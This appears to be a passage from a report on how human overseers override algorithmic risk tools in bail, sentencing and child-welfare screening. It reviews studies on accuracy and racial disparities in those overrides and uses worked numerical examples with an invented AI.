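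Neither way of counting is obviously right. A judge probably means to release a defendant when setting bail they can easily afford, but probably not when setting it out of reach. Records of who was released don't show whether the outcome reflects the judge's intention or the defendant's ability to pay.

The pretrial officers who prepared the reports leaned toward caution. With a supervisor's approval, they could recommend that the judge override the algorithm. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. When the algorithm recommended release, judges detained roughly 40% of defendants if an officer had recommended an override, compared with about 9% if no officer had objected. The officers may have influenced the judges, or both may have reacted to the same facts.

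### How accurate the overrides were

The judges' overrides made decisions less accurate on average. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a random draw, meaning that these judges would have seen less misconduct if they had released the same number of people by lottery. In the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version, they give the same 90% and 10% and say that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

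The averages suggest that the judges went wrong by releasing people who were riskier than those they detained. Of the 3,142 people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice, 29% missed court or had a new arrest (misconduct). The rate for the 3,784 people whom judges detained against its advice has to be inferred. If all the defendants recommended for release had gone free, 13.8% would have committed misconduct, and about 14% of those whom judges did release committed it. The people the judges detained must therefore have had roughly a 12% risk, about the same as the rest.

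In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the judges caught about 11% of the algorithm's misses (*a*) and wrongly detained defendants in about 12% of its correct permits (*b*). Correct permits outnumbered misses by about six to one, so *a*/*b* had to exceed six for these overrides to reduce total errors. The ratio was about 0.9. This figure is rough because a small error in the 13.8% changes *a* a lot, but even at the top of the estimate's margin of error, *a* would be only about twice *b*.

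The lenient overrides look better by the same count. They freed about 2,230 people who committed no misconduct and about 910 who did, so they prevented more errors than they caused. They reduced total harm if a miss is less than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The same-rate comparison can't capture any benefit from releasing more people, because it holds the number of releases fixed and measures only how well the judges chose whom to release.

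The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Surprisingly, the estimated rate if the judges had released everyone is lower, at 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen by about 580 cases, because 6,505 more people would have been free. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true rate could easily be as high as the 15.9% among those released.

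The claim that most judges do worse than chance is therefore much less secure than the claim that they do worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time of the shift | 97% | 41% |
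| Only missed court dates count | 76% | 20% |
| Only new violent crimes count | 94% | 92% |

The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm stays above three-quarters, but the share who do worse than random ranges from a fifth to more than nine-tenths.

The fourth and fifth rows are also evidence against the defense that judges tolerate missed court dates to prevent violence. If they did, they should do better when only violent crime counts, but they do worse. When each kind of misconduct is weighted by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still do worse than the algorithm.

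### The judges who did better

Some judges did have useful information. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a smaller group with a better chance of beating it. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, the smaller group lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the larger group raised it by 3.5.

Luck would produce some gap even if all judges were equally skilled, because the researchers sorted them by their results. But the judges' performance also persisted over time. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise.

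It is hard to tell from a judge's background who will do well. Experience, a law degree and political party made no clear difference, nor did how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among the eight characteristics compared, so it could be a coincidence.

To find the source of the better judges' advantage, Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have gained something from facts the algorithm didn't have. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have decided better by applying their usual habits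 consistently to the facts the algorithm had.

The reports given to judges included some of those outside facts. The less accurate judges held an out-of-state address against defendants much more than the better judges did, although it was only weakly related to the risk of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers that helped predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, without being told what defendants could afford.

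The better judges more often required supervision, addiction treatment or no contact with a victim, which may explain some of their advantage. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct without being any better at judging who is dangerous. The same-rate comparison measures what happened after release, so it can't fully separate a judge's skill at choosing whom to release from the effect of the conditions.

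Angelova and colleagues also found that judges became more cautious after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. Harsh overrides of low-risk cases rose by about as much, but misconduct among those released barely changed. The release rate returned to normal by the fourth shift.

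In signal detection terms, this looks like a temporary change of criterion with no gain in sensitivity. A different judge had usually released the person who was arrested, so direct blame can't fully explain the drop, though the case may have reminded judges how a release can go wrong. The drop appeared only among the less accurate judges, but the difference between them and the more accurate judges falls just short of statistical significance.

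### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic judges always saw the algorithm's advice, so the study can't show what they would have done without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a printout with the tool's scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not manipulate them.

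The recommendation was either a signature bond, which lets a defendant go home on a written promise to return, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. Cash bail therefore counts as the flag, even if the defendant can afford it. The first analysis covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, with 12 months of follow-up.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups, including the cases in which the judge never saw them:

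| | Judge saw the recommendation | Judge did not see it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 70 of 613 (11%) | 89 of 599 (15%) |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 162 of 335 (48%) | 195 of 344 (57%) |
| All disagreements | 232 of 948 (24%) | 284 of 943 (30%) |

When the judge could see the tool's recommendation, he or she overrode it in 24% of cases, and about 70% of those overrides were toward release. The judge's decisions also differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of the cases where it was hidden, so most of the overrides look like decisions the judge would have made anyway. Researchers can't tell this from a court's override count without a comparison group.

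The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the tool. The tool also had little effect on either kind of error. In the counts from Imai and colleagues, misses, meaning defendants who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime, made up 22.4% of the group without the tool and 21.3% of the group with it.

False alarms are harder to count because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Because of randomization, though, the groups with and without the tool should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If more of these people receive signature bonds in one group, fewer in that group must wrongly receive cash bail. The share of all defendants who received a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1% with the tool, so false alarms must have fallen by about 0.7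 percentage points.

Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In their 2025 version, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect on misses, false alarms or their total. With fewer than 2,000 cases, the trial could have failed to detect a change of two or three percentage points. The data are also interim, covering only about 40% of the cases enrolled.

An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Imai and colleagues saw some signs that the tool made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. They describe this evidence as only suggestive.

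Other courts may respond more strongly. In a natural experiment, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, which fits the idea that judges use recommendations as partial protection from blame. But *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds little evidence on when judges' overrides help.

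### Was the Wisconsin judge better than the tool?

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the tool had made every decision, it would have produced substantially more false alarms than the judge, with no clear difference in misses. They conclude that the tool alone is less accurate than the judge, which appears to contradict the mid-Atlantic results.

The two studies make different comparisons, though. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and the judge set it for only 25%. A tool that flags so many more people will usually cause more false alarms, even if it ranks them as well as the judge does. The same-rate comparison in the mid-Atlantic study removes this difference. The Wisconsin study compares the judge with the tool at the tool's lower threshold, so its result may reflect the choice of threshold.

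Whether the data favor the judge over the tool also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new crimes, the data clearly favor the judge only if a false alarm is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Most people who worry about crime would consider a miss worse, and with that weighting the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not clearly favor the tool at any ratio Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

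The Wisconsin judge may still have had better information than the mid-Atlantic judges. That judge received a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or criminal history. The mid-Atlantic judges usually made their decisions before the hearing, based on a report. The hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Under those conditions, a judge can add little information beyond what is in the report.

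Real pretrial tools also leave more room for improvement than the AI in the running example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools, which would rank a random harmful defendant above a random harmless one 64% to 73% of the time. If both groups' scores vary equally, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 2.12 for the invented AI. A person with even modest independent evidence should be able to improve on such a tool, which makes the mid-Atlantic judges' results more disappointing.

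### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much better access to information. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a case for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches county records, including those on past welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioral health.

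For each child, the tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. It converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20. The worker sees one number, the highest score for any child on either measure.

If any child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker may still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. This makes the most serious flags harder to dismiss, and there is no similar rule for low scores.

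After the launch, the county discovered a software fault. Some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores based on incomplete histories. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 calls, from before and after the launch, in which a worker had a real choice.

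Workers did pay attention to the tool. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterward they screened in 71%. Low-risk cases became less likely to lead to an investigation.

Workers also corrected many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They screened in about the same share of cases that should have been mandatory whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

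Workers also corrected scores that were too high, but less effectively than scores that were too low. They screened in 66% of all cases the tool labeled mandatory and 57% of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. Clearing the other 43% of mistaken flags was better than following the tool every time, but more than half of the wrongly flagged families still faced an investigation they might have avoided. At lower displayed scores, overestimates made little difference to what workers did. The need for a supervisor's approval may be one reason workers were better at catching misses.

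The correct score isn't proof that a child was in danger, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what investigators decided after visiting the families. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, but for only 15% of the others. The workers' extra caution seems to have led to visits to families who needed attention, at least in the investigators' judgment. No such check exists for families who were never visited.

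### What made correction work there

The hotline workers heard the call and could search the same county records, which still showed a family's history correctly when the tool had counted it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access, and the time to use it, key factors. Many of the workers' corrections may therefore have restored only information the tool was supposed to have.

Catching faulty inputs is easier than the task the judges faced. A bail algorithm's prediction about a particular person can be wrong even when all its inputs are accurate, because nobody can know for certain who will commit a crime. No record shows the judge which low-risk defendant will be an exception. The Allegheny results are good evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, but much weaker evidence that they can catch wrong predictions based on accurate inputs.

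Training may also have helped, since the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If not, oversight could be good in a tool's first years and gradually get worse as experienced staff leave.

The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the screen had listed the facts behind a score, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

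The study can't show which of these conditions mattered, because the county didn't vary them. The fault also didn't affect cases at random. It could change a score most when a family had a long history for it to leave out, and such families might have alarmed workers for other reasons, including what the caller said.

A limit on investigations may have made the workers more selective. The share of cases they screened in was about 45% both before and after the launch, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could. If so, each added investigation left less capacity for others, and the staff as a whole couldn't respond to fear of missing a child in danger by investigating every family. The mid-Atlantic judges had no such limit on each decision, so after a frightening case they could detain more people for several shifts without releasing anyone in exchange.

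## Race and overrides of pretrial risk tools

Overrides can change both how many errors a system leaves and who suffers from them. If judges override a risk tool more readily for one racial group than for another, the final decisions will be unequal even if the tool treats both groups identically.

### An even-handed AI and an uneven overseer

Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, each with 200 harmful people. The AI from the running example sorts both groups, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in each. The overseer can only add flags and catches half the AI's misses in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of the correct permits in Group A and 10% in Group B:

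| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's false alarms | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms the overseer adds | 36 | 72 |
| Final false alarms | 116 | 152 |
| Final false-alarm rate | 14.5% | 19% |
| Final misses | 20 | 20 |

A harmless person in Group B is about 30% more likely to go to jail than one in Group A. Auditing the AI alone would not reveal this difference, because its error rates are the same for both groups.

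Pooling the groups can also hide the harm. For each miss that the overrides prevent, they jail 1.8 harmless people in Group A and 3.6 in Group B, or 2.7 overall. An agency that considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm would conclude from the pooled figure that the overrides are worthwhile, although they do more harm than good in Group B.

The overseer may know less about people in Group B and so make more mistakes about them. But an overseer with equally good evidence about both groups could also produce unequal false alarms by requiring less evidence before jailing someone in Group B. In the signal detection model, an overseer with a d′ of 1.28 who wrongly flags only 5% of Group A's correct permits would catch about 14 of that group's 40 misses, compared with 20 in Group B. Group A would have fewer harmless people in jail and more harmful people free than Group B. Better information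 about Group B would help an overseer who lacks it, but it wouldn't remove a double standard.

### Kentucky's recommendation of lenient bail

Kentucky gave its judges a risk tool years before telling them how to use the results. By the spring of 2011, the tool had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a past conviction for a violent crime added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense, sometimes including the risk level but not the exact score. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

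House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's incarcerated population had grown for a decade. The law recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk. It also required the phone call to cover the risk level. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. The cutoff was the legislature's choice rather than a result of the scores, and the legislature chose one that would release many more people without payment.

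If money bail counts as the flag, Kentucky's judges could override the law only toward harshness. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so a judge who released one of them without payment wasn't overriding anything. The direction of the overrides therefore reflects how the legislature wrote the law. The number of overrides is better evidence about the judges. Albright's estimates imply that judges still demanded money or refused release in roughly half the cases where the law recommended lenient bail.

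Someone who can't pay money bail can spend a long time in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and the man spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants can't pay a company to post the money.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first detailed study of the reform, using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges changed how they set bail after the law but released only slightly more people. The changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes increased among those released.

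The reform changed bail decisions much more than it changed who was in jail, because many people who owe bail manage to pay it. When a judge drops the demand for money from someone who would have paid anyway, the decision is more lenient but no additional person is released. Judges in Kentucky could also reconsider if a defendant hadn't paid within 24 hours, so some people went home after a harsh first decision.

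In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tools recommended less of it for many defendants. They also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. If those differences correlate with where Black and white defendants live, a statewide recommendation can help one group more than the other.

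### Why judges followed the recommendation at all

Judges in Kentucky could learn a defendant's risk level both before and after the law. If they responded only to information about risk, a recommendation based on the same levels should not have changed their decisions. Albright proposes that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for judges, because a judge who follows the legislature's advice can share the blame if a release goes wrong.

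In her model, a judge who sets lenient bail bears a cost only if the defendant then misses court or is arrested again. A judge who sets money bail bears a cost if the defendant stays in jail. Unlike the earlier cost formula, hers doesn't make this second cost depend on whether the defendant was harmless, because nobody can tell what someone in jail would have done. The judge demands money when:

Pr(misconduct) × C_misconduct > Pr(detention) × C_detention

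Suppose half the people who owe bail stay in jail, and a judge suffers ten times as much from a release that goes wrong as from a detention. The judge then sets bail for anyone with more than a 5% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, the cutoff rises to 10%. Defendants between 5% and 10% are then released without bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

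Albright tested this with cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the scoring rules stayed the same. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk groups, an increase of about half from their starting rate of 31%.

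The groups might have differed in other ways, so she also compared people just on either side of the cutoff. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored 14. The recommendation did not cause all of this gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a past felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points, about 40% of the 16% rate at which people scoring 14 received lenient bail.

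Before the law, officers didn't have to mention the risk level, so some judges may have first started hearing it in June 2011. To find out how many, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that risk levels already played a part in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail at the margin by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

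The most persuasive evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Information about risk can't easily explain the increase, because a judge hardly needs a label to see that these people are low risk.

It is less certain that blame was the reason. Judges may have felt obliged to follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept the default than to explain themselves, even briefly. These motives would also make lenient bail more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and leave high-risk defendants unaffected. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the estimate of the earlier jump is imprecise.

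*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* supports the blame explanation. It found that judges running for reelection were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. An approaching election increases a judge's political risk from ignoring a warning without making the defendant more dangerous.

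### Unequal gains for Black and white defendants

If a recommendation works by protecting judges from blame, its effect may depend on how much protection each judge expects. In the March 2024 version of her study, Albright examined whether Black and white defendants had benefited equally. White defendants made up about 84% of the cases and Black defendants nearly all the rest:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
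|---|---:|---:|
| Average risk score | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Lenient bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
| Increase due to the recommendation, in percentage points | 17.5 | 9.4 |

Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk about equally. Afterward, white defendants in these groups were about ten percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail, and the gap persisted between defendants with identical scores. Among high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, there was no consistent gap before or after the law.

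Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, mainly because they had more missed court dates, felony convictions and convictions for violent crimes. If judges had always followed the tool's recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the judges' departures from the recommendation account for about six points, nearly twice as much as the tool.

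Albright estimates the gap between the two increases at 8.0 points when she analyzes both groups together, with a plausible range of about 1 to 15 based on the standard error. It is therefore fairly certain that the recommendation widened the racial gap, but unclear whether it did so by a little or a lot.

The recommendation also helped Black defendants, even though the gap between the groups grew. Withdrawing it might restore equality, but only by requiring money bail from more defendants of both races.

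### Differences between judges

Albright found that most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, who are elected and mostly work in one county. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone. When she allowed each judge to respond to the law by a different amount, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. At most a small part of it came from individual judges using the recommendation for their white defendants and ignoring it for their Black ones.

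An invented state with two judges shows how this happens. One judge works in a mostly white county and grants lenient bail 20 points more often after the law, for Black and white defendants alike. The other works in a mixed county and grants it five points more often, again for both races:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Increase in lenient bail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly white county | 1,000 | 50 | 20 points |
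| Mixed county | 200 | 200 | 5 points |
| Average increase across the state | 17.5 points | 8 points | |

Each judge treats defendants of different races alike, but white defendants gain more than twice as much because most of them appear before the judge who follows the recommendation. Reviewing either judge's decisions alone would not reveal this gap, and teaching judges to treat their own defendants equally would not reduce it.

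Kentucky's geography makes such an outcome likely. In over half its counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few the share is above 30%. Among the 114 judges with enough cases to compare, those whose share of Black defendants was ten percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about four points less, a large difference given that the average response was 15 points.

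It isn't clear why these judges responded less, but Black defendants benefited less from the reform as a result. Albright suggests that the judges may expect less political cover from a recommendation in racially mixed places. She cites Feigenberg and Miller's finding that courts in the American South are most punitive where about 40% of defendants are Black. But counties with more Black defendants also differ in other ways, and their judges' weaker response is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural. Urban judges might face more competitive elections, or have more experience and firmer habits. Few counties have many Black defendants, so the data can't separate the effect of race from the effect of living in a city.

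Albright's April 2025 version omits the racial results, and she gives no reason for removing them. The abstract her institute displays doesn't mention race either. The new version keeps the findings on how recommendations affect judges but lowers the main estimate at the margin from 50% to between 30% and 40%. Albright (2025) lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in her December 2025 CV.

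Authors often shorten a paper to concentrate on one argument, so dropping a result doesn't necessarily mean withdrawing it. Still, the figures of 17.5 and 9.4 points come from a superseded draft and predate the corrections that lowered the main estimate. Stevenson, using different methods, separately supports the geographic pattern, finding that judges with more white defendants became more lenient after the law. Once she allowed each court to follow its own trend, she found no remaining effect of the reform on racial disparities.

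### The same score, treated differently

Judges in Virginia also applied a risk tool more leniently to some people than to others, but at sentencing instead of at bail. For certain nonviolent crimes, the tool identified lower-risk people whom the judge might divert from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that after the tool was introduced, people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. It found no solid evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

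Albright writes that Stevenson and Doleac's results also suggest that judges are more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score. This resembles the Kentucky pattern, but it is harder to interpret because the results concern sentencing. A sentence is meant to punish as well as to prevent crime, so two people with the same risk may deserve different sentences because of what they did.

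Judges in Virginia often went easier on young defendants because they considered them less to blame, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending and so raises the risk score. A researcher who judged these overrides only by reoffending would count many of them as mistakes. But the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more. That defense is much weaker for racial differences in overrides, because race can't legitimately make someone more or less deserving of punishment.

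Laboratory experiments can remove the differences between courts. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to read short profiles of defendants, including their race, and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Some workers also saw a risk tool's prediction.

The workers who saw the tool's predictions still did worse than the tool alone. Seeing the predictions also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Geography can't explain this difference, because the same people assessed both groups. Individuals can therefore be biased in how they use a tool, even if such bias explains little of what happened in Kentucky.

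The workers had no legal training, however, and their estimates didn't affect anyone's freedom. They also had little information beyond the profile, so race may have influenced them more than it would a judge who has read a police report. The experiment is better evidence that equal predictions can have unequal effects than of how large those effects are in court.

### Why override rates are not error rates

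Override rates depend partly on how many harmful people each group contains, so an agency whose staff override more permits for one group can't conclude from that alone that the staff make more mistakes about that group.

Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another are harmful. The AI has its usual hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups, and the overseer catches half the misses and wrongly flags a tenth of the correct permits in both:

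| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful people | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless people | 900 | 700 |
| People the AI permits | 830 | 690 |
| Permits the overseer overrides | 91 (11.0%) | 93 (13.5%) |
| Share of harmful people released | 10% | 10% |
| Share of harmless people released | 81% | 81% |
| Share of the whole group released | 73.9% | 59.7% |

The overseer overrides more permits in the higher-risk group, and the court's release rate for that group is 14 percentage points lower. But the court's error rates are the same for both groups, because a harmless person has an 81% chance of release in either group and a harmful person has a 10% chance. The number of errors still differs because the groups contain different numbers of harmful and harmless people.

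Error rates can likewise differ between groups even when override rates are equal. If the overseer in this example overrode only 11% of permits in the higher-risk group, the same rate as in the lower-risk group, but still caught half of the higher-risk group's misses, that group's false-alarm rate would fall to about 16.6%. Harmless people in the lower-risk group would then be more likely to go to jail than harmless people in the higher-risk group.

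Comparing people with the same risk score, as Albright did, only partly solves this problem. A judge may hear facts that the score leaves out, and people of different races with the same score may not be equally likely to offend. Her results show that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation, but not how many of the additional white defendants given lenient bail missed court, or how many of the Black defendants not given it would have done so.

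### Comparing people who would behave the same way

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull addressed this problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), using cases from New York City. They asked how release rates would differ between Black and white defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning they would behave the same way if released. In this report's terms, they compared harmless Black defendants with harmless white defendants, and did the same for harmful ones.

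This requires an estimate of how many people in each group are harmful, including those in jail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend the trend across strict and lenient judges to a release rate of 100%, as Angelova and colleagues did, but separately for each race. The rest of the calculation takes three steps:

1. Count the released people in each group who committed misconduct, and divide by the estimated number of harmful people in the group. This gives the release rate for harmful people.
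2. Count the released people who committed no misconduct, and divide by the estimated number of harmless people. This gives the release rate for harmless people.
3. Subtract one race's release rates from the other's, then average the two differences, weighting them by the shares of harmful and harmless people among all defendants.

In the table above, the court releases 10 of the 100 harmful people in the lower-risk group and 30 of the 300 in the higher-risk group, or 10% of each. It releases 729 of the 900 harmless people in the lower-risk group and 567 of the 700 in the higher-risk group, or 81% of each. The measured disparity is therefore zero, although raw release rates differ by 14 points.

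The method detects unequal treatment of Groups A and B that an audit of the AI would miss. Harmful people have the same chance of release in both groups, but the court releases 85.5% of harmless people in Group A and only 81% in Group B. Since 80% of all defendants are harmless, the disparity is 80% of 4.5 percentage points, or 3.6 points.

The result depends on the estimate for people who stayed in jail. If the extended trend implied 80 harmful people in the lower-risk group instead of 100, the method would show a disparity of about one point where none exists. The method also requires judges who see similar defendants, so it would be hard to use across Kentucky, where strict and lenient judges often work in different counties.

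In New York, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential, and the rest to differences in misconduct potential between the groups. They found evidence of racial bias, in which judges hold the races to different standards, and of *statistical discrimination*, in which judges use race to help predict risk.

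Misconduct potential includes rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop, not just on how people behave. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some Black defendants will look more harmful in the data than white defendants who behave identically. The method would then treat part of the gap in release rates as justified.

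Risk tools can also discriminate by race. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, a machine learning algorithm recommended release for white defendants in New York City eight percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. The training data didn't include race or ethnicity, but other facts about a defendant can correlate with race. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, gave similar results.

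The gap of 3.3 points that would have remained in Kentucky if judges had always followed the recommendation may therefore include unequal treatment, so it is not a standard of fairness. Judges who depart from a tool's recommendations can widen an existing disparity, as they seem to have done in Kentucky, but they could also reduce it.

### When overrides narrow the gap

Workers at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline appear to have reduced a racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of hotline decisions and interviewed some of the workers. If the screening tool had decided every case alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was nine points.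 The workers interviewed said they considered a family's situation as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical because the tool has never made decisions on its own. That is a fair criticism of reading the 20 points as something that happened to families, but it matters less for judging the overrides, since measuring their effect requires estimating what would have happened without them. After the county supplied an updated dataset, the researchers repeated their analysis and reached the same main conclusion.

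*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, found that racial gaps later in the process narrowed after the county introduced the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped develop the tool, so they had an interest in the result. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. The two studies can both be right if workers and the tool together produce smaller gaps than either would separately.

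A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, nor is a larger override rate necessarily worse, because neither measures whether the decisions were correct. The workers may have spared Black families needless investigations, or they may have left some Black children in danger whom the tool would have caught. They could also have narrowed the gap by investigating more white families. Telling these possibilities apart would require each group's error rates, which selective labels make hard to estimate.

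The hotline workers could correct the tool in both directions. An overseer who can only add flags has far fewer ways to narrow a gap between groups. If an AI wrongly flags 10% of harmless people in one group and 19% in another, the overseer can't release anyone in the second group, so the only way to equalize the rates is to jail more harmless people in the first. With 800 harmless people in each group, that would mean jailing 72 more people without helping anyone the AI had wrongly flagged.

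## Review procedures that allow correction in one direction only

Judges and probation officers who correct in one direction usually have the power to correct in the other. Some review procedures remove that choice because only one kind of output reaches the reviewer, or only one kind of change is possible. Four current examples are:

| Procedure | What comes up for review | What the reviewer can do | Errors out of reach |
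|---|---|---|---|
| Checking face matches | Faces that software has matched | Reject the match | Matches the software missed |
| "Safety net" in breast screening | Scans a radiologist read as normal and an AI finds highly suspicious | Reopen the case | Needless recalls, and cancers the AI overlooks too |
| Clinician review of insurance denials | Proposed denials | Approve the treatment | Approvals of unneeded treatment |
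| Permission prompts for AI agents | Actions the agent proposes | Block the action | Useful actions the agent never proposes |
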